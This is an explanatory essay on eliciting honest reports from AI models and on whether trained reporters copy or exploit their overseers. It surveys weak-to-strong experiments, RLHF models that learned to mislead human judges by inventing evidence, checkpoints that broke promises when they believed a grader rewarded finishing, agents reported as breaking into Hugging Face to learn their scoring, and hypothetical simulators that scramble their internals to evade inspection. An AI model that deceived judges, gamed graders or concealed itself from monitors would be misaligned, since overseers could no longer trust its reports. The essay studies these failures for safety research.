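Judgements seem to compress best when they combine many considerations that the overseer can assess separately, as the slow judge did with its criteria. Comparing transit systems could be similar to the extent that cost, usefulness and risk are separate questions. Training on similar cases also helps, which is probably why a chess network can judge a new position well after billions of examples.

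Judgements are hard to compress when each step depends on the exact result of the previous one, as in long calculations, or when they rely on information the model doesn't have and can't infer. They are also hard to compress when even a small error rate is unacceptable. A chess network can play well despite missing some tactics, but a safety inspector that misses some ways to steal the diamond may not be good enough.

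Some of the SmartVault's camera flaws are easier to detect in a single pass than others. An overseer might check a hundred known flaws one at a time, but the checks are independent, so a wide network can do them all at once. This saves time but not total computation, so a penalty on computation would still count all hundred checks unless the network found a way to skip some. A flaw that appears only after a long sequence of changes inside the camera's software would be much harder to detect in a single pass.

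However, the predictor also has a limited number of layers. The direct translator can report a flaw only if the predictor has already found it within those layers. A human simulator of similar depth could then, in principle, learn the same shortcut. On such a question, developers cannot count on forcing the simulator to do much more extra work than the predictor did to find the flaw, however long the overseer took to reach the same answer.

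## Do trained models copy their overseers' mistakes?

A low-compute model threatens the expense defence only if it reproduces the overseer's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Researchers can test this by training a model on labels that include known errors and checking which of those errors it reproduces.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

The best-known experiments come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They expected that people would one day have to supervise models much smarter than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

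Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, its student 70%, and the same large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap from 60% to 80%. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

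Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, they recovered only about 10%. This last result is discouraging because predicting preferences is the most like an overseer's job of the three kinds of task.

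The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student gives the same answer on 85. At most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so at least 15 are wrong, which is half of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on the ChatGPT task, but developers need correct labels to identify the peak.

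Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This may not hold when the supervisor is human, which is the case that matters for concerns about human simulators. A GPT-4-sized model's training data teaches it little about how a tiny classifier goes wrong, but contains an enormous amount of text by people, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that human errors may therefore be much easier for future models to imitate.

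An extreme test of whether students copy their supervisors' mistakes added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student could imitate the supervisor with almost no work. The average share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With a better training method, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

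This is their most relevant experiment for the expense defence. The supervisor made the same mistakes and took as much compute to run as before. Only the compute needed to predict it had changed, and that removed nearly all of the student's advantage.

### What later work has changed

The 2024 experiments did not explain why a student would be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the initial training of two families of open language models. Early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success also correlated with how clearly a model's internal activations represented the relevant concept.

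So the labels seem to work partly by drawing out information already in the student model. Burns and colleagues had found a hint of this. Training a large model on a weak supervisor's labels, some of which were wrong, made the correct answers easier to read from the large model's activations. A simple classifier, trained on correct labels to read those answers, was right 72% of the time before the large model's training and 78% afterwards.

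Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. In that analysis, the student improves at first and then reaches a ceiling set by the supervisor's bias.

Much more of the gap can now be recovered, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The student had to judge which chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97% within five days.

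Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own judgement. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust. So although a student can learn to copy predictable mistakes, developers can also use their predictability to correct for them, provided that the student's own judgement is better than the supervisor's in those cases.

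There are two reasons to be cautious about the 97%. The agents could submit their predictions for scoring against correct labels as often as they liked, which nobody supervising a superhuman model could do. And when the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

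### A bound on what the student inherits

Burns and colleagues had noticed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this. They call the difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and showed that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

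All three quantities are average squared differences between numerical answers. The result also needs the following assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a *convex* set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds, for example, if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that fits the supervisor's labels best, over the whole distribution of questions and not just a sample.

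The proof is geometric. It treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The student's functions form a convex region (one with no dents) that contains the truth but may not contain the supervisor. Training takes the student to the point in this region nearest the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

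Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08. The student's error is then at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If the misfit is zero, the student gives exactly the same answers as the supervisor, so its error is also 0.20.

A student therefore cannot match its overseer perfectly and also become more accurate than it. The misfit of 0.08 counts as a failure if distillation is judged by how closely the student matches the overseer, but as a gain of at least 0.08 if it is judged by accuracy. Under these assumptions the misfit can never exceed the overseer's error, so the two standards disagree less as the overseer improves. With an overseer whose error is 0.02, the misfit is at most 0.02 on average, although the remaining errors may be the ones that matter.

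Developers can't get this gain by training the student badly. The bound applies only to a student that fits the labels as well as it can, so the misfit must consist of errors the student can't represent. Other theories also need something to stop the student from learning the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists differences in capacity, heavier regularization (roughly, a stronger push towards simple solutions) and stopping training early.

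A penalty on computation could serve the same purpose. If the overseer's mistakes take too much computation to reproduce, a penalized reporter will omit them, leaving them in the misfit. This comes close to a formal version of the argument that a model won't copy mistakes that take too much computation to simulate. But the functions that a network can compute quickly need not form a convex set, and the penalty would not exclude mistakes that are quick to predict.

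The assumptions matter a good deal. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which most of the truth lies outside what the student can represent. The supervisor's labels, the student's answers and the misfit, which is 1, are the same in both cases, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. Developers could not work out which case they were in from any amount of unlabelled data. They would need some labels known to be correct, which are hard to get when the overseer is the best judge available.

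Charikar and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions, which added error terms to the result. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, where a model predicts a category instead of a number. It also weakened the convexity assumption, again with an extra error term. The principle therefore holds more widely than the original theorem, but we should not expect to measure a large language model's honesty by its misfit.

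### Random and systematic mistakes

How the bound treats an error depends on whether the student can represent it, so we need to know what kinds of errors a student can represent. Burns and colleagues ran experiments on this using science questions and the internal features of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model.

In the first experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features, and the student was the same kind of classifier using all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor. The second experiment used correct labels with some flipped at random, so that they were wrong as often as the supervisor's but in no predictable way. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels.

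The third experiment combined the two. The supervisor used 300 features, and the researchers then added random errors to its labels. The student learned the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the random errors.

Larger models also quickly learned systematic mistakes when the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions. The students often kept improving throughout training when the researchers instead spread the same number of wrong labels at random. Both sets of labels were equally accurate, so an overseer's error rate is a poor predictor of how much harm its errors will do.

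Li and Cai make the same point with an example in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. If the student can't represent the largest component of the error, its error is 3. If it can, its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisors'.

When amplification combines the answers of many copies of a model, it removes random mistakes but not shared ones. An amplified overseer may therefore be wrong less often, while a larger share of its remaining mistakes are the kind that a student copies. The overall effect could still be good. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a series of weak models, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong, and used their combined answers to supervise a stronger model, which improved by up to 3.2%. Unlike copies of a single model, though, the weak models were trained to differ from one another.

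### Exploiting a predictable judge

So far the student has learned from fixed labels. A model trained on a judge's approval can also learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model that predicts people's ratings. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The judges then had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

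| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general chat ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | – | 18.3 points higher |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three, but the models had learned to be more convincing. On the passages, they invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A method that was almost perfect at detecting a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance at detecting these wrong answers.

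The programming reward is especially interesting for the expense defence. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched people check programs and found that they mostly wrote a few simple tests. The researchers then rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. Actual correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49.

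Two quick tests predicted the judges' verdicts better than the truth did, even though the judges had up to ten minutes. A correlation of 0.59 is far from a perfect simulation, and the judges were students under time pressure. Still, the expense defence is meant to avoid cases like this, where most of what was predictable about a fairly slow judge came from a habit that took almost no computation to imitate.

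These models could have learned to write convincing answers by trial and error, without any internal representation of the judge. Newer models do appear to reason about their judges.

### Models that reason about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen when the task doesn't mention this. According to OpenAI's account of the study, metagaming became more common over part of the training, in tests of alignment and ability and in games. A critical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes how the researchers read some of the transcripts and quotes their caveats that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful cheating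 remained very rare.

Reading a model's reasoning can't show whether its thoughts about a grader affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same o3 checkpoint, each on thousands of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

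| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint followed the grader far more closely than the earlier one. The trend was similar, averaged over 14 tests, when the choice was between harmless styles of code. The model increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences between users, the company and the law changed comparatively little.

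These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the public version of o3. The researchers also chose programming because they expected to see the effect there. But the change from 9% to 87% is hard to explain if the model had only picked up habits that tend to earn rewards, because its behaviour depended on what it thought the judge wanted.

Højmark and colleagues review similar evidence from other models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the model's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation had evidently helped the model earn reward.

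The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

None of this shows that a model can reproduce a long chain of an overseer's reasoning. "The grader rewards finishing the task" is about as simple as a belief about a judge can get. But it was enough to change the model's behaviour, which is a problem for the expense defence.

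### When honesty takes less work

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession", a report on whether it had complied with its instructions. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession didn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that had cheated on the task lost no reward by admitting it.

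The researchers hoped that telling the truth would be easier for the model than lying. The model has just produced the answer and often has the information it needs to describe what it did. To pass off a false confession, it would have to invent a story and convince the judge. The expense defence rests on the same bet about the direct translator, which reports on a diamond rather than on the model's own conduct.

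The results were fairly encouraging. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of that honesty was present before training.

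A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. And because the judge decides what counts as honest, a predictable blind spot in the judge could in principle let training teach the model to confess only to what the judge can detect. That would make the model a rather narrow kind of human simulator. The argument for confessions is strongest for blatant misconduct, because both the model and the judge can detect it.

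Other researchers avoid the overseer's mistakes by not using an overseer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that needs no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model. One task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80%, the same accuracy as with correct labels. The model could easily find the right answers on this task, and giving it examples labelled by people made its results worse.

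But truth isn't always what stands out in a model. The same researchers showed this by pretending to prefer poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a good poem with the word "sun".

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied the more worrying case where something else stands out more than the truth. They gave a model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Methods that otherwise found the correct solution got worse, and some picked up on the character's opinion. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method tested was reliable, including methods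 trained on easier questions with correct labels.

The character's opinion is a small-scale example of the human simulator's answer. Removing the overseer's labels removes one pressure towards reporting people's beliefs instead of facts, but it doesn't make those beliefs harder to find, because a language model still represents them to predict text.

### Overseers that take less compute than their students

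Most of these experiments use an overseer that takes less compute than the model it trains. Burns and colleagues paired students with supervisors whose initial training used up to millions of times less compute. Agrawal and colleagues used combined supervisors that take more compute than a single weak model, but these are still meant to stand in for people who know less than the student. Højmark and colleagues described an automated code grader to their models. Even in the study of human judges, people spent minutes on each answer only in the final evaluation, and the reward during training came from a reward model or two short tests.

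The 2026 expert-proxy study comes closer to testing the expense defence, because its expert was a more expensive model than the policy. But it measured how highly the expert rated the policy's work, not whether the policy had copied the expert's mistakes.

A direct test would vary how much compute the overseer takes to run while keeping the rate and regularity of its mistakes fixed. This is difficult because an overseer that takes more compute will usually make fewer and different mistakes. The experiment that added the supervisor's answer to the prompt instead kept the supervisor fixed and made it trivial to predict. The students' gains almost vanished, but this doesn't show that they would have grown if the supervisor had spent longer thinking.

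## Under what assumptions can both hopes hold?

Both hopes hold if training produces a low-compute model that matches the overseer by computing the true answers. A low-compute human simulator may match the overseer just as well, so whether both hopes hold depends largely on which of the two models scores better in training. An example with invented numbers shows what determines which one does.

### Three reporters compared

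Suppose developers score each reporter by

disagreement with the overseer + 0.001 × units of computation,

and training finds the reporter with the lowest score. The direct translator takes 10 units and disagrees with the overseer on 1% of questions, because the overseer is wrong about those and the translator is right. A full simulation of the overseer never disagrees but takes a million units. A shortcut simulator guesses what the overseer would say in 5 units, and disagrees on a fraction *m* of questions.

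| Reporter | Disagreement | Units | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct translator | 1% | 10 | 0.020 |
| Full simulation | 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortcut simulator | *m* | 5 | *m* + 0.005 |

The shortcut beats the translator when *m* + 0.005 is less than 0.020, that is, when *m* is below 1.5%. This condition doesn't depend on how much computation full simulation takes, so the shortcut would still win at any *m* below 1.5% if the overseer took a billion units instead of a million.

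The next table gives three cases. Distillation counts as a success if the winning model's answers differ from the overseer's on at most 2% of questions.

| Case | Translator disagrees | Shortcut disagrees | Translator's score | Shortcut's score | Distillation | Expense defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Poor shortcut | 1% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.205 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Good shortcut | 1% | 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.010 | Succeeds | Fails |
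| Model lacks the knowledge | 30% | 20% | 0.310 | 0.205 | Fails | Fails |

Both hopes hold if the shortcut is poor, because training then finds the translator, which is also a good distilled model. It agrees with the overseer 99% of the time and takes 10 units of computation instead of a million.

The good shortcut is more worrying because it agrees with the overseer more often than the translator does, so a developer who measured only agreement would prefer it. But in every thousand yes-or-no questions, the shortcut disagrees with the overseer on only five, so it must repeat at least five of the overseer's ten mistakes.

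When the model lacks the knowledge, the translator has little to translate and the shortcut guesses better. Neither hope holds, but developers can tell from the 20% disagreement that something has gone wrong.

### What the overseer's expense still buys

It still helps somewhat that full simulation takes a lot of computation, because developers can then use a smaller penalty. A penalty of 0.001 per unit is far larger than needed to rule out a simulation that takes a million units. One ten-millionth per unit would be enough, since the full simulation would then score 0.1 and the translator about 0.01.

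A small penalty helps if translation is slow, as it may be with a very large predictor. If the translator needed 1,000 units, the original penalty would give it a score of 1.010, which is worse than even the score of the shortcut that gets about a fifth of the overseer's answers wrong. With the smaller penalty, the translator would score 0.0101 and easily have the best score.

But a smaller penalty also allows longer shortcuts. A simulator that took 10,000 units and disagreed on 0.5% of questions would have scored 10.005 under the original penalty. Under the smaller one, it scores 0.006 and beats the translator.

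Developers need to know how quickly a simulator's disagreement with the overseer falls as the simulator uses more compute. The compute needed to run the overseer marks only the endpoint of that decline. If an overseer takes a million units of compute to run, a simulator might match it almost perfectly with 50 units, or still match it very badly with 500,000.

### Truth as the shortcut

The most natural way to reconcile the hopes is to expect the poor-shortcut case nearly everywhere. In that case, knowing the facts would be the quickest way to predict the overseer's correct answers, and no comparably quick method would predict its mistakes.

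One objection is that even rare mistakes can favour the simulator. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, his early two-headed proposal, Christiano points out that a small advantage in fitting the labels dominates if the dataset is large enough. Suppose training starts with a 1,000-bit bias towards the translator, and the overseer gets one label in a thousand wrong. A translator that gives each mistake a one-in-a-thousand chance needs about 10 bits to encode each one, while a simulator that predicts the mistake needs almost none. After about 100 mistakes, or 100,000 labels, the translator has lost its initial advantage.

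Developers could respond by scoring answers more forgivingly. Christiano and colleagues suggest generating an alternative to each answer and giving the reporter a loss of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. A simulator then gains only when the overseer is confidently wrong, and not from copying the overseer's phrasing or opinions about borderline cases.

This also weakens the training signal. If a reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it does stay, that answer isn't clearly worse than 90%. Christiano and colleagues thought developers could deal with this by sampling many possible futures from the predictor and asking the reporter about each, so that it describes definite events.

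The remaining errors still have to be very rare. With a billion labels, developers might need an error rate of about one in a billion, whereas with 10,000 labels a rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. They don't have to check every label that carefully if they have some questions on which the translator and the simulator disagree, because they can estimate which training labels most influence the reporter's answers to those questions, and then relabel or discard them. A handful of bad labels would plausibly stand out in this way, provided that training would favour the translator without them.

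That proviso is the weak point. Suppose developers remove every mistake from the labels. In the invented example, the translator then has no disagreements and scores 0.010, but a shortcut that predicts all the remaining answers in 5 units beats it with 0.005. Perfect labels remove the simulator's advantage in accuracy but not in speed. Training therefore favours the translator only if looking up the answer in the predictor is quicker than guessing what the overseer would say, even when the overseer is right.

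### Choosing questions that resist shortcuts

Both hopes would hold if shortcuts failed on some questions and developers could find those questions, because each hope would then apply to different questions. Amplification would use the many questions on which the overseer is easy to predict, while the reporter would learn from a few that developers select because the overseer is hard to predict on them. For example, the shortcut might disagree with the overseer on 0.5% of ordinary questions and 20% of the selected ones. If the reporter needs few labels, developers might even be able to use a very expensive overseer for the selected questions.

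The reporter's training set would have to consist almost entirely of hard questions. Suppose half of it is ordinary questions, and a reporter can tell the two kinds apart with one unit of computation. It can then score 0.010 on ordinary questions by using the shortcut and 0.020 on hard ones by translating. The extra unit adds 0.001, so its average is 0.016, which beats the translator's 0.020. If developers leave out the ordinary questions, the same reporter scores 0.021 and loses to the translator by only 0.001.

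Leaving out the easy questions doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers can only label situations the overseer understands, but they want honest answers about situations it doesn't. *ELK Proposal* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") considers a component that translates accurately only when a person could understand the situation. Such a component would pass any training of this kind. The proposal calls it an implausible result of training, because the component would have to check whether the current question could have come from the training set. This seems right when the check has no other use, since it would take computation without improving performance in training. It's less reassuring when easy questions make the check useful.

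Developers also can't be sure which questions resist shortcuts, and a question that resists them in one model may not in the next. Christiano and colleagues advise training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. Human simulators tend to fail by being reassuring when something is wrong, so if only one reporter reports tampering, it is more likely to be honest than dishonest. This approach would need only one reporter to have learned from questions that do resist shortcuts.

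If 20 reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 1% of safe plans, developers who reject a plan after a single alarm will reject about 18% of safe plans. That may be acceptable when there are plenty of plans to choose from. But the argument for trusting a lone alarm no longer holds if training rewards any of the reporters for sounding alarming or for being different from the others.

### Honesty as a useful step

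Even when the shortcut is poor, the translator may not have the lowest score. Suppose the shortcut that disagrees on 20% of questions also flags its unreliable answers. A hybrid reporter could run the shortcut on every question and translate only when an answer is flagged. On average it would take 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 units and disagree with the overseer on 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% of questions. Its score would be 0.009, less than half of the translator's.

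This hybrid isn't honest, because it will repeat the overseer's mistakes wherever the shortcut is confident, but it does contain a complete direct translator. In two footnotes, Christiano and colleagues say they would be happy with this. Honesty would not have to be the best policy, as long as the best reporter had to be able to translate in order to score well. They thought this would address the hardest part of the problem, finding any training question at all to which direct translation is the answer.

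Developers would still have to extract the translator. If they knew what the shortcut was, they could hold it fixed and train a second component to maximize the combined score. The shortcut already does everything that guessing can do, so the second component would contribute most by translating. The developers could then discard the shortcut and use the translator alone.

In practice, developers won't know what shortcuts a reporter has learned. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest *imitative generalization*, a search for the information that would most improve people's predictions, perhaps a long set of notes about how the world works. A second network learns how a person would answer after reading a given set of notes, so developers can test many versions without asking anyone to read them. The search also favours notes that people find plausible.

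To extract a translator, developers would run this search on the reporter's own training task:

1. Ask a person with AI helpers to get the best possible score, counting both disagreement with the overseer and computation.
2. Search for the notes that most improve the score. If translation is a useful step, the notes should include rules for translating the predictor's knowledge, along with whatever shortcuts help.
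3. Give the same person the same notes, but ask for truthful answers instead of high-scoring ones.

The method is attractive because of its third step. A trained network that mixes translation with guesswork offers no way to turn off the guesswork, but a person who understands both can be asked to translate without guessing.

Christiano and colleagues put the chance of reaching the starting point, where the penalties are improved enough that a typical bad reporter would rely on knowledge of translation, at under 50%. The search would then have to find useful notes about as well as ordinary training finds useful shortcuts. They thought human judgement about which notes are plausible might give the search an advantage, but writing something down in a form people can use may take far more computation than building it into a network.

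A deeper objection is that imitative generalization may need an honest translator before it can produce one. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano had come to expect that the notes would sometimes need to include neural networks that translate between the model's thinking and human language. Training those networks raises many of the same difficulties as training a reporter. A discussion of *Notes on Learning the Prior* likewise suggests that the method could be made safe if "something like ELK" already worked, because developers could then restrict the model to knowledge that people can interpret.

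The argument isn't quite circular, because the extraction method starts with a score that already makes translation useful. A translation network inside the notes would have to improve that score, and developers could test it on the hardest questions. But they would still be choosing between networks they can't read, which is roughly the problem they started with.

### Making the predictor explain itself

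*ELK Proposal* proposes making translation useful for prediction. The predictor would have to run part of its computation through a fixed copy of a person's reasoning. An encoder would put the predictor's knowledge into a form the human reasoning can work with, and a decoder would return the conclusions to the predictor. Honest translation should help, because a person who knows that the diamond has gone can reason better about what happens next. When the predictor has finished, the encoder would pass its final knowledge to the human copy, and the reporter would only have to read off the answer.

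An encoder might translate honestly when the person is helping to predict and dishonestly when somebody is about to ask a question. To prevent this, developers would vary when the handover happens and how long the human reasoning runs, so that the encoder couldn't distinguish the two cases. This deals well with the ordinary human simulator, because simulating the overseer's beliefs uses time that it needs for prediction.

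Evan Hubinger found a way around it. The encoder could show the person what several extra cameras would record if they existed, instead of describing the room. This would be accurate and helpful on the training examples. But a clever enough robber could fool the extra cameras as well, and the person would wrongly conclude that the diamond was safe.

The proposal's author accepted this as a definite counterexample and put 90% on every simple design having one. The general difficulty is that a predictor can use people's reasoning in many ways without telling them the truth. For example, one commenter suggested that the predictor might show a person several video clips and ask which looked most realistic.

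### Keeping the reporter from modelling the overseer

Another way to reconcile the hopes is to give the distilled model X information that makes the overseer easy to predict, and to withhold it from the reporter so that the reporter would have difficulty predicting the overseer. Many entries to the Alignment Research Center's prize tried to create this difference.

Some have proposed inspecting the reporter for signs that it contains a model of a human. For example, developers could train another network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalize the reporter if that network succeeded. The network should predict behaviour much better from the activity of a human simulator than from that of a direct translator.

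The Center's counterexample is a simulator that scrambles its internal activity so that it gives the same answers but no other network can use its human model. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can do anything with it except run it. Scrambling takes extra computation, but a simulator that is much faster than the translator can do it and still be faster. In the good-shortcut case above, the shortcut could use almost 10 more units for scrambling and still be faster than the translator.

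A scrambled simulator could therefore outscore the translator, which is enough to defeat a proposal under the Center's worst-case rules, but training might not find one. Scrambling that works only when every part is in place might be very hard to learn in small steps, although the penalty would also favor simpler kinds of concealment that training could find more easily.

Other entrants proposed to let the reporter see less of the predictor. The human simulator needs the forecast video, while the translator needs the intermediate results that led to it, so developers might be able to supply one without the other. The Center considered several versions:

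| What the reporter sees | Why it may still simulate the overseer |
|---|---|
| Whatever it chooses, with a penalty for looking at more | It sometimes takes less information to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| A fixed selection for each question | The predictor may store the same kind of fact in different places each time, so a translator can't find it either |
| A random selection | If simulation needs much less information, almost any selection that is enough for translation is enough for simulation too |

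Christiano and colleagues considered a different approach, which ties the reporter to one predictor. A translator interprets one predictor's representation of the world, so it outputs gibberish if that representation changes. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with too many predictors. But a simulator could check a few details of the predictor before answering, and output nonsense if they were wrong. This check takes very little computation and makes the simulator look as specialized as the translator. The simulator has to store a description of the predictor, but that description may be short even for an enormous predictor, if the same simple rules apply throughout.

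All these methods work against a simulator that does not conceal itself. But when simulation takes much less computation than translation, a simulator can usually add concealment and still use less computation than the translator. Successful distillation makes this more likely. Withholding information therefore works best when the translator already has an advantage. If translation is already nearly as fast as simulation, even a little extra computation for concealment could make simulation slower than translation.

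### Accepting a human simulator

Developers could also stop trying to avoid human simulators. If the amplified overseer's knowledge includes all of the model's, a simulator that reports the overseer's beliefs will be as informative as a translator. The good-shortcut case would then be a success, and developers would not need the overseer to be computationally demanding to simulate.

The overseer has to meet a very high standard. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* argues that it has to be able to learn or access all the knowledge the model has.

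In an example from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI can reasonably say that miasma was present, because people use that word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. But suppose a poisoner obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten. An honest reporter shouldn't attribute their illness to miasma, but a simulator will if the overseer can't tell poisoning from miasma.

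The main objection to relying on the overseer is that gradient descent may learn things faster than people and their helpers can. Christiano and colleagues offered a partial reply: the overseer could study the finished predictor instead of repeating every discovery. They compared this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in, along with a computer to run it. Civilization might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules, but perhaps only a few years to match the running code to familiar things such as people and chairs, since the right match might be obvious once someone found it.

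They were not satisfied with this reply because nobody had explained how people would recognize the right match in general. Without that explanation, an overseer who studies the predictor still has to choose between an interpretation that reports what the predictor knows and one that reports what people expect to hear.

### Does a better judge only move the problem?

Some questions have no single honest answer for the overseer to know. A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives the example of how to design a chair. Many true replies are possible, and choosing between them requires some idea of what the person asking cares about. An honest reporter would then need a model of people, which makes it harder to say how it should differ from a simulator.

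Christiano suggested dealing with such questions through a debate about which answer is better, with an honest reporter to settle the factual points. Two systems might argue over a chair's design and use the reporter to find out whether the chair would hold a person's weight. The commenter objected that this mostly moves the problem, because developers would then have to choose between honest judgements and predictions of human judgements, instead of between honest answers and predictions of human answers.

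The objection is right that a judge can be as predictable as anyone else. A model trained to win debates might learn which arguments persuade the judge, whether or not they are good. But this problem is smaller than the original, because the judge doesn't have to work out whether the diamond is still there; the reporter provides that fact. The remaining questions are largely about values, and for these, a prediction of what a well-informed person would decide is fairly close to what developers want.

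Christiano and colleagues also hoped that developers could postpone most of the difficult questions about values. They wanted answers only to questions that are unambiguous to anyone who understands what happened, such as whether people are alive and well. If AI systems could keep people safe and leave them room to learn, people could work out later what else they wanted. A reporter limited to unambiguous questions would need much less knowledge of people's preferences.

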